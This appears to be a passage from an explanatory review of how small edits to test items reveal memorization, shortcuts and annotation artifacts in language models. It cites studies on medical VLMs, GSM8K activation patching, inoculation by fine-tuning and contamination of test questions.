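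When the edited reasoning was labelled as outside evidence, LLaVA-Med gave the implied answer 33.3% of the time and MedGemma 55.9%. When the text replaced the model's own reasoning, the figures were 73.5% and 61.6%. Rewording the evidence without changing any clinical facts changed only 1.7% of LLaVA-Med's answers and 2.8% of MedGemma's, so general sensitivity to wording can't explain the results. Following instructions explains some of the results, because the evidence prompt told the models to rely only on the text, and MedGemma's figure fell from 55.9% to 46.9% without that instruction.

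Directional scoring added little here because most of the questions behind the main results have a yes-or-no answer. If the answer is no longer "yes", it is almost always "no", which is also the answer the edit implied. For MedGemma, the share of answers that changed equaled the share that matched the implied answer. Directional scoring is more useful when there are many possible answers, as in most math problems, because a model thrown off by the edit is then unlikely to give the implied answer by luck.

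The check that edits were minimal was also weak because GPT-4o-mini counted its own changes. A separate rule, meant to exclude edits that changed almost nothing, favored edits where the two versions shared fewer than 75% of their distinct words. This disfavored the smallest edits because LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about 11 words. If one word changes in a sentence of ten different words, the two versions share 9 of their 11 distinct words, or 82%.

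Scoring each kind of edit separately revealed a weakness that didn't show in the averages. When the text was labelled as evidence, LLaVA-Med followed 42.4% of edits about whether something was present but only 3.4% (one in 29) of those that swapped left and right. A doctor might care more about that failure than about the overall score.

The direction of a change can also reveal an effect too small to change many answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Swapping the person's gender flipped the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than a paraphrase did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about half a unit, which is a clear bias.

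When an edit breaks a familiar method, testers can instead check whether the model's answers shift towards the original one. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. The models often gave the original puzzle's solution or explanation, which suggests memorization, as with the round-table problem.

### Evidence from inside the model

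Researchers can also examine what happens inside a model when a small edit changes its answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of original and edited GSM8K problems. Half the edits changed names, and half changed the format of numbers, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original but failed the edited version.

They then tried to reverse some of the flips by *activation patching*, the kind of swap Studdiford and Lupyan made with attention heads. They ran the model on the edited problem, replaced its activity at the changed words with its activity from the original problem, one layer at a time, and checked whether this restored the correct answer.

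| Model | Flips after a name change | Flips after a format change | Flips that patching reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The flip rates are surprisingly high, given that changing only the names had little effect on scores in GSM-Symbolic. The flip rates leave out problems that went from wrong to right, so they don't show how far accuracy fell. The study also had no control edit, so some of the flips may reflect sensitivity to any change. Others may be answers that didn't follow the required format.

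The patching results differ too much between models to be due to chance. If each model's 60 flips were a random sample, the true share of reversible flips would be between about 59% and 82% for Llama-3-8B and at most 6% for Qwen2.5-7B. But Han and colleagues took the first 60 flips for each model, and all three models are small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

The results suggest that the edit disrupts Llama-3-8B at a few identifiable points, while its effect on the other two models is more spread out. They don't show whether the original answer came from a method or from memory. Restoring Llama-3-8B's activity on the word "Maya" could bring back the right answer either because the model had memorized a problem about Maya or because it had a sound method that an unfamiliar name disrupted.

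A more informative experiment would patch a model's activity between two problems with different answers. Suppose the model is given a problem in which Maya packs 27 rolls in bags of 3, but its activity at the "3" is replaced with activity from a problem with bags of 9. If the model is calculating, its answer should change from 9 to 3, while a memorized answer should stay at 9 or change to a number other than 3.

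Han and colleagues also tried to repair the models by shifting their activity on edited problems towards its usual state on the original problems. This fixed 12.2% of Llama-3-8B's flips, 7.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 5.2% of Mistral-7B's. As they had predicted, the repairs worked best on the model that responded best to patching. But Han and colleagues report no comparison with random shifts of the same size, which might also correct some wrong answers.

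### When a pass is misleading

A model can also pass an edited test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, especially after training on similar edits. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, used such training to find out why models failed. They trained a model on a small number of edited questions, then tested it on other edited questions and on ordinary ones. If a little training fixes the failures and the model still does well on ordinary questions, the original training data probably lacked examples like the edited questions. If training doesn't help, the problem is probably in the model itself.

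ESIM, a language inference model of the time, showed both patterns. Adding "and true is true" to the hypothesis lowered its accuracy, but training on 100 such examples recovered more than 90% of the loss. Training on misspelled sentences barely improved its accuracy on them. On sentence pairs that tested numerical reasoning, 100 examples recovered all of the loss, but the model got much worse at ordinary questions.

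ESIM is unlikely to have learned arithmetic from a hundred examples. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve more than 80% of the numerical questions. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and "neutral" was the right label for 95% of those. The edited questions had their own annotation artifacts, which the model had probably learned. In another dataset, the distractor sentence always came at the end of the passage, so a model could pass by ignoring the last sentence.

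Testing a trained model only on edited questions can also hide a drop in its performance on unedited ones. Yang, Huang and colleagues, who built GSM-DC, found such a drop when they trained Llama-3.2-1B on problems with few distractors, but not when the training problems had many. After training with few distractors, the model's score on problems with distractors rose to 65%, but it scored 67% on problems without them, compared with 82% after training without distractors. On longer problems without distractors, it scored 7%, compared with 17%. The choice of edits therefore matters as well as their number.

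Earlier work on edited training data found similar limits. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that minimally edited sentence pairs helped no more than a similar number of ordinary pairs, and could make models less robust on difficult examples. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* suggests this may happen because a model can learn to rely too much on the few features that editors tend to change. Such a model can do worse than one trained without edited data.

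Developers can train a model on a test without meaning to, because published questions can end up in training data. Searching that data for exact copies won't find reworded ones, a problem that *DVD* (2026) calls *variant contamination* and proposes a way to detect. Publishing a test lets outsiders check its questions but also lets future models learn from them, as with the audited distractors that *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* released. GSM-NoOp is unreleased, so outsiders can't check it, but few models can have trained on more than its printed examples.

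Those distractors might contain an artifact of their own. All three printed examples that failed the audit begin with "though" or "although", and none of the three that passed do. Six examples are too few to show that this pattern holds for the whole set. But if a test's distractors usually began with "though", a model could learn to skip whatever followed the word and pass without judging relevance.

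Testers can catch this by putting a relevant fact after the same word. If they add "though she drops three of the rolls and throws them away" to Maya's problem, 24 rolls remain and she fills 8 bags, but a model that skips the clause will still answer 9.

Using a language model to write the edits doesn't remove the risk. Proebsting and Poliak checked a sample of labels by hand in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), an earlier version of their study of model-written inference data. They agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of those in the human-written SNLI, so GPT-4's labels were at least as good. But GPT-4's data were much easier to label from the hypotheses alone, and checking the labels would not have revealed this problem.

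GPT-4's hypotheses also shared patterns with human-written ones. A classifier trained on human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's and 72% on new human-written ones. A model that had learned the shortcuts in an old dataset could therefore score higher on a new dataset written by a language model than on one written by people. Many of the words that gave away the answer in the model-written data also appeared in the instructions, so wording from the examples that testers give a model to imitate can become an artifact.

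Testers can run the same check on distractors by training a simple classifier to predict, from the added clause alone, whether it changes the answer. A clause like "three of the rolls are burnt" matters in some problems and not in others, so the classifier should usually do poorly. If it does well, a language model could also pass the test using only the added clauses.
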